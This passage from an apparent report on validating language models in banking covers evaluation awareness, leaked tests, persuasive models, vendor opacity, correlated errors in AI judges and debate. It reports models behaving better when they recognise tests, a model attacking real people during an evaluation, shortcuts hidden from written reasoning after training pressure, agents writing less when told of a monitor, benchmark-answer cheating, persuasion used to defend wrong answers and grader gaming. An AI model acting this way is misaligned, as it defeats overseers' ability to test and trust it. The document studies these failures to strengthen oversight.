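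*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a simpler experiment that changed only the prompt. The task tempted a model to take a forbidden shortcut, and half of the comparison added a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell from 57% to 53%.

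The post presents the result as tentative because it rests on one task and a few days' work. Also, few real tests are so easy to recognize. But the post also describes an ordinary programming task in which Fable 5.2 exploited a flaw in the scoring. The model's very low cheating rate on most of the obvious traps would have been a poor predictor of its behavior on that task.

Other studies found smaller or less consistent effects. The review *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff added and removed remarks about tests in the reasoning of open models, with limited effect on the models' answers. It also cites Aranguri and Bloom, who found that such remarks made one open model, Kimi K2.5, refuse more requests. An early experiment, *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, steered models' internal activity towards or away from awareness of being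 tested. Donnelly and colleagues report that the effect on safety differed between models in both direction and size. A model may behave worse in a test if it treats the consequences as unreal.

But a test can have real consequences. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had no part in the evaluation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, replayed the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently went ahead in situations where it said, when asked directly, that real people would suffer. The researchers advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. A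 bank should do the same if a payment agent breaks a limit and its reasoning describes the payment as fake.

The experiments show that models' awareness of being tested can change their behaviour, but they do not support a single estimate of how much. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of training or because they recognised the tests, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

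Anthropic publishes a related measure, in which a second model examines readings of internal activity and scores whether awareness of a test shaped a real choice. Mythos 5.2 reached the threshold in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little idea of how the choices changed, or by how much. This is a good objection, because a validator cannot correct a test result without knowing at least whether it is too favourable or too harsh.

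### What a validator can learn from written reasoning

Reading a model's reasoning might reveal that it suspects a test or is taking an improper shortcut, but training can make this evidence less useful. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which the company accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts act on the model's written reasoning. Google reports that shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

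Training makes a model less likely to produce whatever is penalised. If the penalty depends on the model's written reasoning, the model can avoid it by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing less about them. Google cited the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

A validator who searched this model's reasoning for shortcuts would have reported a large improvement, even though the model was taking more shortcuts that its reasoning didn't mention. The reasoning alone would not have revealed this change, so the validator would have had to compare it with what the model did, or learn from the vendor that the training had affected the reasoning.

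The reasoning can also change because someone is reading it. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less when it told them a monitor was watching. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) concludes from AISI's tests that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

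Banks often see even less than these researchers do, because a vendor may supply only a summary of the reasoning. In *Value Leakage* (2026), summaries of Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning left out about half of the evidence that the model was aware of a test. Clear awareness appeared in 5.1% of the full reasoning texts but only 2.6% of the summaries, and weaker signs appeared in 53% of the full texts and 29% of the summaries.

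Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for AI companies, argues that outside evaluators need access to models' internal workings to deal with models' awareness of being tested, whether spoken or unspoken. Such access would help, but the tools are not yet reliable. Donnelly and colleagues trained an open model to put a special sign in its answer when it recognised a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. They tried three kinds of methods for detecting this recognition from the model's internal activity. On the same scale as before, where guessing scores 0.5, the best method of each kind had a median score between 0.63 and 0.72 across four sets of prompts. Each did little better than chance on at least one set.

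So an admission in the reasoning is worth following up, but a clean page of reasoning is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

### Tuning to the test

A model can also do too well on a test because of what its developer did beforehand. In the simplest case, the test questions leak into the training data. Much of a language model's training text comes from the internet, where many public tests are also posted, sometimes with their answers. Suppose a model can correctly answer 70% of new questions, but has memorised the answers to 200 of a test's 1,000 questions from its training data. It will get 200 + 0.7 × 800 = 760 questions right, or 76%, but will still answer only about 70% of a loan officer's new questions correctly.

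A model with internet access may be able to cheat on a test without having memorised the answers. *Where We Are on Evaluation Awareness* reports that on BrowseComp, a public test of web research, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to find the test's answers online and decrypt its data instead of solving the problems. AISI monitors its own cybersecurity tests for cheating and treats the number of attempts it detects as a minimum.

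Knowing how a test works can be enough to change how a model behaves on it. Donnelly and colleagues cite an experiment by Deckenbach and colleagues in which models learned from texts about the design of evaluations. The models then scored as safer, even when they never mentioned a test. Researchers publish their methods, so a vendor could train on such texts without meaning to cheat.

Companies can report results selectively even without a leak. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies had privately tested several versions of their models on a popular public ranking of chatbots and could choose to publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

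Chance alone can make the best of 27 versions look better than the rest. Suppose that all 27 can answer 70% of questions, and that each takes a separate test of 1,000 questions. The standard deviation of each score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000), or about 1.4 percentage points. On average, the highest of the 27 scores lies two standard deviations above the mean, so the company could publish a score of about 73% for a model no better than the others. The gain would be smaller if every version answered the same questions, because their scores would tend to rise and fall together.

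A bank can avoid much of this by using its own loan files, which have never been on the internet. But the files become a less useful test if developers keep adjusting the prompt until the model does well on them. The bank can guard against this by withholding some recent cases from the developers, as it would to check whether a default model was fitted too closely to old loans.

### How much do 3,000 clean tests prove?

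Suppose a validator runs 3,000 tests of whether a language model will approve a loan that breaks the bank's rules, and it never does. The validator can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is no higher than about 0.1%, because at that rate the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − 0.001)^3,000, or about 5%. A rate of 0.1% could still mean about 100 bad approvals in 100,000 applications.

Now suppose the model recognised 96% of the tests, as a cautious reader of AISI's figure for Mythos 5.2 might assume, and never fails a test it recognises. Only the other 120 tests can then reveal a failure. Solving (1 − p)^120 = 0.05 gives an upper bound of about 2.5%, or 2,500 bad approvals. The same 3,000 clean results are now consistent with 25 times as many failures.

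Both calculations assume that the tests are independent, that they resemble real applications and that the validator would notice every failure. The larger bound also assumes that the recognised tests provide no evidence and that the other 120 are typical of real use. It counts a test as recognised whenever the model considered whether it was being tested, which is probably too pessimistic. But the model may also have recognised some of the 120 without mentioning it.

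The most important assumption is that recognised tests provide no evidence. A model may suspect a test without changing its behaviour, and if it behaves the same either way, all 3,000 tests provide useful evidence. Between these extremes, the upper bound is roughly 3 / (120 + 2,880r), where r is the failure rate in recognised tests divided by the rate in unrecognised ones.

The experiment with the Fable models gives an idea of what r might be. When the prompt mentioned a benchmark, Fable 5.1 cheated 93% as often as when it didn't (53 / 57), and Fable 5.2 cheated 21% as often (7 / 34).

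| Failures in recognised tests | Unrecognised tests that would give the same evidence | Upper bound on failure rate | Bad approvals per 100,000 applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| As common as in unrecognised tests | 3,000 | 0.10% | 100 |
| 93% as common (like Fable 5.1) | 2,800 | 0.11% | 110 |
| 21% as common (like Fable 5.2) | 710 | 0.42% | 420 |
| None | 120 | 2.5% | 2,500 |

These ratios come from cheating on a programming task, so they are only a rough guide to lending. They may also understate the effect, because a model can suspect a test even when nobody mentions one. But they show that a model can recognise tests often without weakening the evidence much, if its behaviour barely changes when it does. With Fable 5.1's ratio, the bound hardly moves even though the model recognises 96% of the tests. A validator would therefore learn more from measuring the change in behaviour than from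 counting how often the model mentions a test.

### From alignment tests to a bank's routine tests

Most of this evidence comes from tests that give a model an opportunity to misbehave, and a model can pass these tests by declining. A bank's routine tests more often require a correct answer, such as a borrower's income from a set of accounts, and recognising the test does not enable a model to read accounts it otherwise could not. The model might check its work more carefully, and the test would then overstate its accuracy, but it has less room to improve than in a test of misbehaviour.

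A model's behavior also seems to depend on what kind of test it takes a request to be. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, the open model Qwen3-32B sometimes described a request as a test of its abilities and sometimes as a test of its limits. It was 24 to 46 percentage points more likely to comply when it described the request as a test of ability. Routine bank tests look like tests of ability, and loan officers want the model to follow instructions anyway.

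Recognising a test can also lead a model to do worse on it. O'Brien warns in *Evaluation Awareness* that a model may deliberately underperform on a test of ability to appear less dangerous. There is little reason to expect this when a bank tests how well a model reads accounts, and if it did happen, the bank would be more likely to reject a good model than to accept a bad one.

Some ordinary tests are easier to recognise than others, though. Donnelly and colleagues found that another open model, Qwen3.5-27B, remarked that it was facing a test question in 34.5% of its answers to a well-known multiple-choice exam. The rate was 7.5% for a collection of real conversations and 2% for one set of tool-use tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) tested 15 models on questions containing hints about someone's preferences, and 11 of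 them treated the exchange as a test in fewer than 5% of cases. A validator who submits past loan applications in their original form will probably raise less suspicion than one who turns them into exam questions.

Banks run some tests that resemble alignment tests. They need to know whether an agent stays within its authority, reports its own mistakes, and refuses a loan officer who asks it to overlook a missing document. US examiners have been asking about these kinds of limits. A model can pass such tests by behaving well only when a situation looks like a test, so validators should give a clean record on them less weight than an equally clean record on tests of how well it reads accounts.

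Validators also cannot assume that a new model will react to signs of testing as its predecessor did. Mentioning a benchmark had little effect on Fable 5.1's behavior but a strong effect on its immediate successor's, so a bank would have to measure the effect again each time the vendor replaced the model.

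## Do human validators have the skill and access to catch a model's errors?

Human validators often lack the skill and access to catch a model's errors. Reviewers who are short of time accept many wrong answers that read well, and a language model can persuade them to drop a correct objection. Heads of model risk at British banks say this kind of checking takes a lot of staff time and it is not always clear who should do it. Skill alone would not be enough, because the vendor decides how much of a model outsiders may examine.

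### Consultants who challenged GPT-4

In "GenAI as a Power Persuader", Randazzo, Kellogg and colleagues studied what happens when professionals try to check a language model's work. Consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) used GPT-4, released in 2023, to analyse a fictional company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. Walsh, in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, reports that the researchers logged 4,339 prompts from 72 consultants. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives a total of 244, which probably includes consultants who did not try to check the answers.

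GPT-4's replies became more persuasive as consultants kept questioning it. At first it added statistics supporting its original recommendation. If a consultant persisted, its replies included apologies, praise and promises to be open about its work, but the recommendation stayed the same. Further questions brought a wider mix of arguments, claims of credibility and friendly remarks. The researchers classified these tactics as appeals to credibility, logic or emotion. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that the model gave users large amounts of data and analysis they had not requested.

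The apologies could mislead a bank. Suppose a validator objects that a credit memo plays down the risk of broker loans. The model thanks the validator, corrects one figure, adds a table of industry growth rates and still recommends the loan. The challenge looks successful because the file now contains an objection and a correction. SR 11-7 suggested judging validators' influence by whether their work led to changes, and a bank that counted every change would treat this correction as evidence of influence.

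Downes (2026) objects that the study used an old model, GPT-4, and doubts that its business case had a correct answer. If it had none, the model may have been defending a reasonable view. The second objection is probably weaker. In an earlier experiment with BCG consultants, run by a team that included some of the same researchers, human graders and GPT-4 marked answers to a business case as right or wrong and agreed on more than 95% of them.

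Downes also points out that models imitate how people respond when asked to validate an answer. This is a fair point, since a consultant who asks for a justification should expect one. The consultants also chose when to object, so the longest arguments may have started with the worst answers. And a count of the model's persuasive tactics doesn't show how many consultants changed their minds because of them.

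### When it helps to be persuaded

A reviewer is sometimes right to give in to an argument. In the lending policy example, the model is right 80% of the time and the reviewer 70%. They disagree in 380 of 1,000 cases, and the model is right in 240 of these and the reviewer in 140.

If the reviewer never drops an objection, the bank makes 700 correct decisions. Now suppose the reviewer drops half of all objections in response to the model's counterarguments, correct and mistaken alike. That removes 70 correct objections and 120 mistaken ones, so the bank makes 750 correct decisions. If the reviewer instead dropped 90% of the mistaken objections and only 10% of the correct ones, the bank would make 902 correct decisions.

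So a persuasive model can improve a bank's decisions, especially if its arguments are more convincing when it is right. But a validator's job is to find the model's errors. In the second case, the validator's report would contain only 70 of the 140 errors the validator had originally noticed, and the model would look better than it is.

### Training on human approval

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual form of preference training, may be one reason a model can persuade people even when it is wrong. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge a model's answers from before and after this training, then compared the judgements with the known correct answers. The evaluators had three to ten minutes for each answer, and the human part of the study took 150 hours.

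Evaluators accepted the models' answers more often after training, but the models were no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 18 points on programming problems.

Suppose a bank's model gives 800 right answers and 200 wrong ones, and a reviewer accepts 90% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. The reviewer then accepts 720 right answers and 80 wrong ones, so 10% of the accepted answers are wrong. If the reviewer instead accepts 64% of the wrong answers, an increase of 24 percentage points, the accepted answers include 128 wrong ones, or 15%. The reviewer now accepts 60% more wrong answers, even though the model's accuracy hasn't changed.

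The trained model sometimes selected or invented evidence for a wrong answer on the reading questions. On the programming problems, it wrote faulty code that passed the evaluators' own tests. The faulty code is more worrying for validators because they also rely on tests they design themselves.

These figures should not be applied directly to the models banks buy today, because Wen and colleagues trained small models and companies have since changed their training methods. A validator may also have days to study a case, although a loan officer checking a memo may well have only ten minutes.

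### More claims than a reviewer can check

More recent experiments, mostly about politics, show that current models can be persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) ran two survey experiments with 19,145 people and found that models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI changed political views more than standard campaign advertisements did. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. Validators, unlike voters, have a professional duty to check what they read, so the effect on them could be smaller.

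A larger study by Hackenburg and colleagues, with nearly 77,000 people, also checked whether the models' claims were true. According to The Decoder, the most persuasive models were much less accurate than average. When GPT-4o was prompted to use a lot of information, 62% of its statements were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. Chen and colleagues report a contrasting result on how much such prompts increase persuasion, so using a lot of information may not always make a model more persuasive.

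An answer is harder to check when it contains more claims and a larger share of them are false. Suppose a reviewer needs three minutes to verify each claim. If an answer has 20 claims and 78% are accurate, four or five are false, and the reviewer can check them all in an hour. If an answer has 50 claims and 62% are accurate, 19 are false, and checking them all would take two and a half hours. A reviewer who stopped after an hour would leave 30 claims unchecked, about 11 of them false.

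### Why models give in to some objections and resist others

GPT-4's persistence with the BCG consultants seems to conflict with the evidence on sycophancy, in which models often abandoned correct answers as soon as a user objected. Much of the difference probably comes from the task. Sycophancy tests often call for a single fact or verdict, so a model can agree with an objection only by changing its answer. A business recommendation has many parts, so GPT-4 could tell a consultant "You are correct in your assessment" and adjust a detail while still defending its conclusion.

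The reviewer's wording also affects how a model responds. Asking "Why do you recommend this brand?" prompts the model to give arguments, while saying "I think the other brand is better" gives it an answer to adopt. But some models in Huang and Zhang's experiment changed their answers more often in response to mere doubt than to an opposite opinion, so a validator cannot predict a model's response from the wording alone.

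Models also differ in how readily they change an answer. GPT-4 was the least affected of the five assistants in the 2023 sycophancy tests, so its persistence with the consultants is less surprising. Clear evidence in the file can also help, and it mostly seemed to for the newest models in Wang's audit experiment.

A model should accept a good correction and resist a bad one, so a validator needs to try both. A model that never changed its position would get full marks on a test that used only misleading arguments. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) tests over several turns whether models change their position in response to both corrective and misleading arguments.

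A model may apologise for a correct figure or defend a wrong one at length, so a validator who does not know the right answer can learn little about the figure's accuracy from either response.

### What helps reviewers

The most useful advice from the BCG study is to check facts outside the chat. If a memo puts a borrower's debt payments at 40% of income, the reviewer can calculate the ratio from the borrower's accounts, and the model's replies can't affect the result. Walsh also recommends asking for neutral, academic answers instead of confident ones, and using other AI systems as critics.

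Software can also point reviewers to passages that need checking. MIT Sloan Management Review's *With Generative AI, Overconfidence Is a Vice* describes a field experiment at the consulting firm Accenture. Business researchers used a tool that highlighted possible errors and omissions in a model's text, to slow people down where mistakes were most likely. Gosline, a researcher at MIT, recommends prompting users this way in *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*.

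How much such a tool helps depends on how many errors it misses. Suppose a long memo contains ten errors and a reviewer working alone finds four. A tool highlights six of the errors, and the reviewer confirms five of them. But the reviewer reads the rest of the memo less carefully and finds only one of the other four errors, so the total rises from four to six. If the tool highlighted only two errors, and the reviewer found both and two of the other eight (again a quarter), the total would be four, the same as without the tool. A bank should therefore measure how many unhighlighted errors its reviewers find, as well as the total.

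Reviewers also need to know which text came from a model. In *GPT in the Loop*, Yang, Allen and colleagues found that managers at a leading consulting firm could not identify content written with GPT when nobody told them its source. A bank that wants extra checks on such content has to label it, because experienced readers may not recognize it.

A bank can also give the language model less to do. Tavasoli, Sharbaf and Madani (2025), in *Responsible Innovation*, suggest letting a model interpret documents while ordinary software applies the rules. In the earlier example, a language model could extract a borrower's income and debt payments, and a short program could calculate the ratio and assign the risk rating. The validator would still have to check the extracted figures, but could verify the rule by reading a few lines of code. This approach won't work for a judgement such as whether a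 company's managers are competent.

### Validation teams in banks

Bank validators have more time and training than most people in these experiments, but they have many models to review. At a meeting held by the consulting firm Oliver Wyman in October 2025, heads of model risk management from ten British banks and building societies reported that validating AI output, and written or other qualitative output, took a lot of resources. Documenting and managing the extra models covered by the PRA's rules had already required significantly more staff.

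The participants also wanted clarity about whether the developers, the model risk team or a specialist validation unit should do the testing. They were still debating what counted as a model, and acknowledged that staff could have an incentive to classify a tool as something else to avoid the extra work. If a team can keep its chatbot off the list of models, the validators won't test it, however skilled they are.

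Part of the skills gap they described was among developers. Many AI teams and vendors come from outside banking and don't know how banks work or what compliance requires. A validator who understands credit may therefore have to question a developer who understands language models, with neither able to judge the whole system. This makes it harder for the validator to follow SR 11-7's warning about relying on the developer's account.

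Oliver Wyman sells advice on these problems, and ten institutions are a small sample. But the participants were responsible for the work and had little to gain by describing their own controls as incomplete.

Validators also lack an agreed standard for deciding when they have done enough. Krishan Sharma, a model risk leader at Citigroup, notes in *SR 11-7 in the Age of Agentic AI* (2026) that SR 11-7 gave little guidance on how well a bank must be able to explain a complex model. Sharma also warns that the usual validation tools become less effective when a system changes between reviews without being formally redeveloped. SR 26-2, which came out two months after the article, settles neither question for language models because it excludes them.

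The workload can be large even for a single system. Suppose a validator wants to run the 3,000 tests from the previous section on a model that drafts credit memos, and needs ten minutes to judge each memo. Judging the memos alone would take 500 hours, or about 14 weeks for one person working 35 hours a week. If the vendor replaces the model every six weeks, the validator will never finish testing one version before the next arrives. Three validators could finish in just under five weeks, but this one model would then take up most of their time.

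A team in this position will probably test fewer cases or read them faster. Testing 300 memos would take 50 hours, but even if none failed, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 1%, ten times the bound from 3,000 tests. Reading faster would bring the validators closer to the conditions in Wen's experiment, where people had only a few minutes for each answer.

### What vendors keep to themselves

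More staff would not solve the problem of access, because a bank that buys a language model seldom sees the model's training data, its weights (the numbers that determine how it turns a prompt into an answer) or a full schedule of updates.

A validator needs the training data to rule out that the model saw the test questions in advance, and needs the weights to examine the model's internal activity for signs that it recognises a test. If the vendor changes the model without notice, last month's results may describe a system that the bank no longer uses. The validator can detect such changes by repeating a fixed set of cases every week, but the vendor may be the only one who knows why the answers changed.

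A bank has limited power to demand more from its AI vendor. Sharma points out that many banks depend on a small number of AI vendors, often outside the reach of bank supervisors. This dependence also weakens the protection from each bank's own checks, because a fault in one vendor's model could affect many banks at once.

Even governments depend on the vendor's cooperation. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute, AISI. AISI did test another Anthropic model, Mythos 5.2, before its release in November. A company that can choose which models to submit has the same kind of control that Gujarat's factories had when they chose their auditors.

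### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Between August and October 2026, Anthropic gave an outside reviewer far more access than a bank could expect. METR, a California non-profit that tests advanced AI models, spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR reviewed performance data for released and unreleased models, figures on computing power and staffing, and employee surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 employees. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says METR relied on these records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models.

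Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The evidence left a lot of room for judgement. METR's main analysis of benchmark scores gave a speedup of 1.9 times, but other reasonable assumptions gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. The team said a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it.

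Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information before publication. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic redacted it on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see the range of estimates and roughly what is missing, but they cannot check whether the redacted evidence favours a figure near 2 over one near 1.3. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

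An earlier risk report from Anthropic gave METR, which had access to the private version, much more reason to object than it gave readers of the public one. According to Brinsa, the public version, from August, said AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version called it plausible that the company had passed that level, and METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low but thought that Anthropic might already have crossed its own early warning threshold.

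METR has also disagreed with a company that gives it access. In May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and criticised the sample size and question framing of the company's staff survey. This is some evidence of independence, though METR still needs companies to invite it back.

Studies of AI companies can be published without heavy redaction. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a METR pilot study of risks from AI agents inside the companies. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The later study dealt with how fast Anthropic was improving its models, and that information is more valuable to competitors.

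Financial auditors normally publish their opinions but not the private company records behind them, and investors rely on those opinions. But the auditors usually have a legal right to see the records, and inspectors can examine the auditors' working papers. METR had access only because Anthropic agreed, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

A committee of the British Parliament has asked to see METR's full report. White (2026) refused on Anthropic's behalf in a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. Confidential access would let someone else check METR's reasoning without giving the details to Anthropic's competitors. Bank supervisors already inspect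 banks' private models this way, but they have legal powers over the banks. A bank cannot pass those powers on to its validators when they ask an AI vendor for the same kind of evidence.

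## Can other AI systems supply the independent challenge?

Other AI systems can take over part of a validator's work, mainly by reading far more output than people have time for. They are weaker as an independent check, because language models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes. They also do poorly on judgements that have no agreed right answer. It is still unclear whether an AI agent adds anything to the ordinary software a bank could use to validate its models.

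### How a model judge works

A model judge is a language model that grades or criticises the output of another. Its prompt normally contains a standard, the original request and the answer to be graded. One prompt in *Jagged Judges* (2026) contains a safety policy, an assistant's reply to a user, and instructions to act as a safety judge and return a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe". Another calls for a score from 1 to 5. To check a credit memo, a bank could replace the safety policy with its lending rules and ask the judge whether each figure in the memo matches the borrower's accounts.

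Banks want model judges because they are fast and cheap. In the previous section, one validator needed 500 hours to judge 3,000 memos. If a model judge takes ten seconds per memo and the bank runs 20 copies at once, the same job takes 25 minutes. At three cents a memo, it costs $90, compared with $75,000 for a validator whose time costs $150 an hour. The bank could repeat the whole test every time the vendor updated the model.

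The quality of the verdicts depends on how carefully the bank sets up the judge. *HandsOnAid* (2026), which tested a first-aid assistant, used four judges from different vendors and left out Google's Gemini because it is related to the Gemma models. The researchers hid which version of the assistant had written each answer, gave the judges a reference answer and a scoring guide, and mixed in some answers with known faults, which all four judges marked down. On the real answers, any two judges gave exactly the same score only 53–64% of the time, but their scores were within one point of each other 92–98% of the time. A one-point difference has little effect on an average over hundreds of answers, but it can change the decision on an individual memo if the bank rejects every memo that scores below 4.

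### What a second checker adds

Suppose a batch of memos contains 1,000 errors, and two checkers each miss 20% of them. The first checker leaves 200 errors. If the second checker's misses are independent of the first's, it catches 160 of these, and 40 errors (4%) pass both.

If both checkers find the same errors hard, and the second misses 60% of what the first missed, 120 errors (12%) pass both, three times as many as before. The second checker still misses 20% of all errors, so the bank would see no difference if it tested each checker separately.

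Researchers measure this overlap with a statistic called error consistency. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, define it as

k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where agreement is the share of cases in which the checkers are both right or both wrong. Two independent checkers who each miss 20% of errors would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them. In the second case above, both miss 12% and both catch 72%, so they agree on 84%, and k = (0.84 − 0.68) / 0.32 = 0.5.

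| Share of the first checker's misses that the second also misses | Errors that pass both | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (independent) | 4% | 0 |
| 60% | 12% | 0.5 |
| 90% | 18% | 0.88 |

A less accurate checker can therefore be the better choice. A person who misses 40% of errors, but independently of the first checker, would reduce the 200 remaining errors to 80. The model judge in the middle row leaves 120, even though it misses half as many errors as the person when working alone. This assumes that the memo's fluent prose has not already persuaded the person. If it has, the person's misses would also depend on the model's.

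### How often models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) ran the largest study of shared mistakes, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, looking only at cases where two models were both wrong. Each question had three wrong answers, so models that chose among them at random would have matched a third of the time. On average, pairs of models matched 60% of the time. In a second collection, with 349 models and more possible answers per question, pairs matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance.

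Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their makers and designs differed, so buying from a different company only partly solved the problem. One model from Google and one from Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although no public information linked the two models.

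Errors overlap most among the most accurate models, and a bank would probably choose two of these. Goel and colleagues found the same trend when they compared each of 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers. Both studies used multiple-choice tests and models that companies have since replaced, so their figures may not hold for credit memos written today.

A more recent result suggests that the problem persists. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) examined ten harmful answers that one safety judge had confidently passed. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, from different companies, each caught only one of the ten. Both caught the same one, which an older open model from OpenAI had also caught. Among answers where the first judge was unsure, GPT-5.6 Sol caught eight of nine harmful ones but also flagged about a quarter of the harmless ones.

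The sample is tiny, and the two human annotators did not always agree on what counted as harmful. Still, the results matter for how a bank uses a second judge. The second judge seems most useful when the first is unsure, and a bank could save money by sending on only those cases. But someone else would then have to find the first judge's confident mistakes, and these results suggest that another model may not find them either.

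Models at different banks can also make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each picked a language model at random to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. Independent random rankings would have left out only 0.3%. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so not all of the rejections were errors. But if one bank's model wrongly rejects a borrower, the next bank's model may do the same. Nagaraj and Lee argue on theoretical grounds that when many agents share one underlying model, adding more agents does not dilute the common risk. They want limits on this dependence before something goes wrong, because monitoring cannot remove it.

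### Judges that favour their own kind

Shared errors distort a judge's overall scores as well as hiding individual mistakes. Suppose a judge marks another model's answers to 1,000 questions by comparing them with its own. The model is right on 600 questions, and the judge has the right answer to 550 of these. On another 150, both are wrong. If their wrong answers match 60% of the time, the judge accepts 90 wrong answers along with the 550 right ones, and reports 640 right answers instead of 600. If the wrong answers matched only a third of the time, the judge would accept 50 wrong answers and reject 50 right ones, so the total would happen to be correct.

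Kim and colleagues found this inflation in practice. Judges overrated less accurate models, especially those from the same company as the judge, and underrated more accurate ones. A bank that uses its best model to grade a cheaper one should therefore expect inflated scores.

Goel and colleagues tested whether AI judges favour models that resemble them. Nine judges, working without an answer key, marked the answers of 39 models to 8,707 hard questions. The researchers used a multiple-choice version of the same questions to measure the models' accuracy and similarity. In one case, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct, and 67% of a large Llama model's. On the multiple-choice version, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%, so the judge had ranked them in the wrong order.

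Every judge gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to its own. This held after the researchers controlled for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. They acknowledge that this does not prove that similarity causes the favouritism, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to another without also making it less capable.

Earlier work, including a 2024 study by Panickssery and colleagues, had found that judges favour their own text. The usual precaution is to pick a judge that did not write the answers. Goel and colleagues' results suggest that this is too weak, since a judge can also favour a different model that is similar to it. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each pairing of judge and model against known answers. A bank therefore still needs people to mark a sample of the memos.

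Using several judges does not remove the need for that sample. *aipsy-judge* (2026) used three leading models to judge 3,000 chatbot messages for psychological safety. It treats the results only as a measure of agreement between the models, and draws no conclusion about whether the chatbots were safe until the models' judgments have been compared with people's. A bank could easily be less careful, because three matching verdicts look like strong evidence.

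The system under test can also adapt to a model judge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is a commentator's impression and not a measurement. But a bank could produce the same effect itself. If developers keep rewording a memo assistant's instructions until a judge's scores improve, some of the improvement may come from habits that the judge happens to reward. Validators who then use a different judge may not notice if both judges reward the same habits.

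### Debate

A second model can argue against an answer instead of grading it. In a debate, two models defend opposite answers, and a less capable judge, either a person or a smaller model, decides which is right. Supporters hope the judge will recognise flaws that it could not find alone once an opposing model points them out.

Khan and colleagues tested debate between language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). The debaters could read a long story and the judges could not. Human judges answered questions about the story correctly 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without any help. Model judges were correct 76% of the time after a debate and 48% without help.

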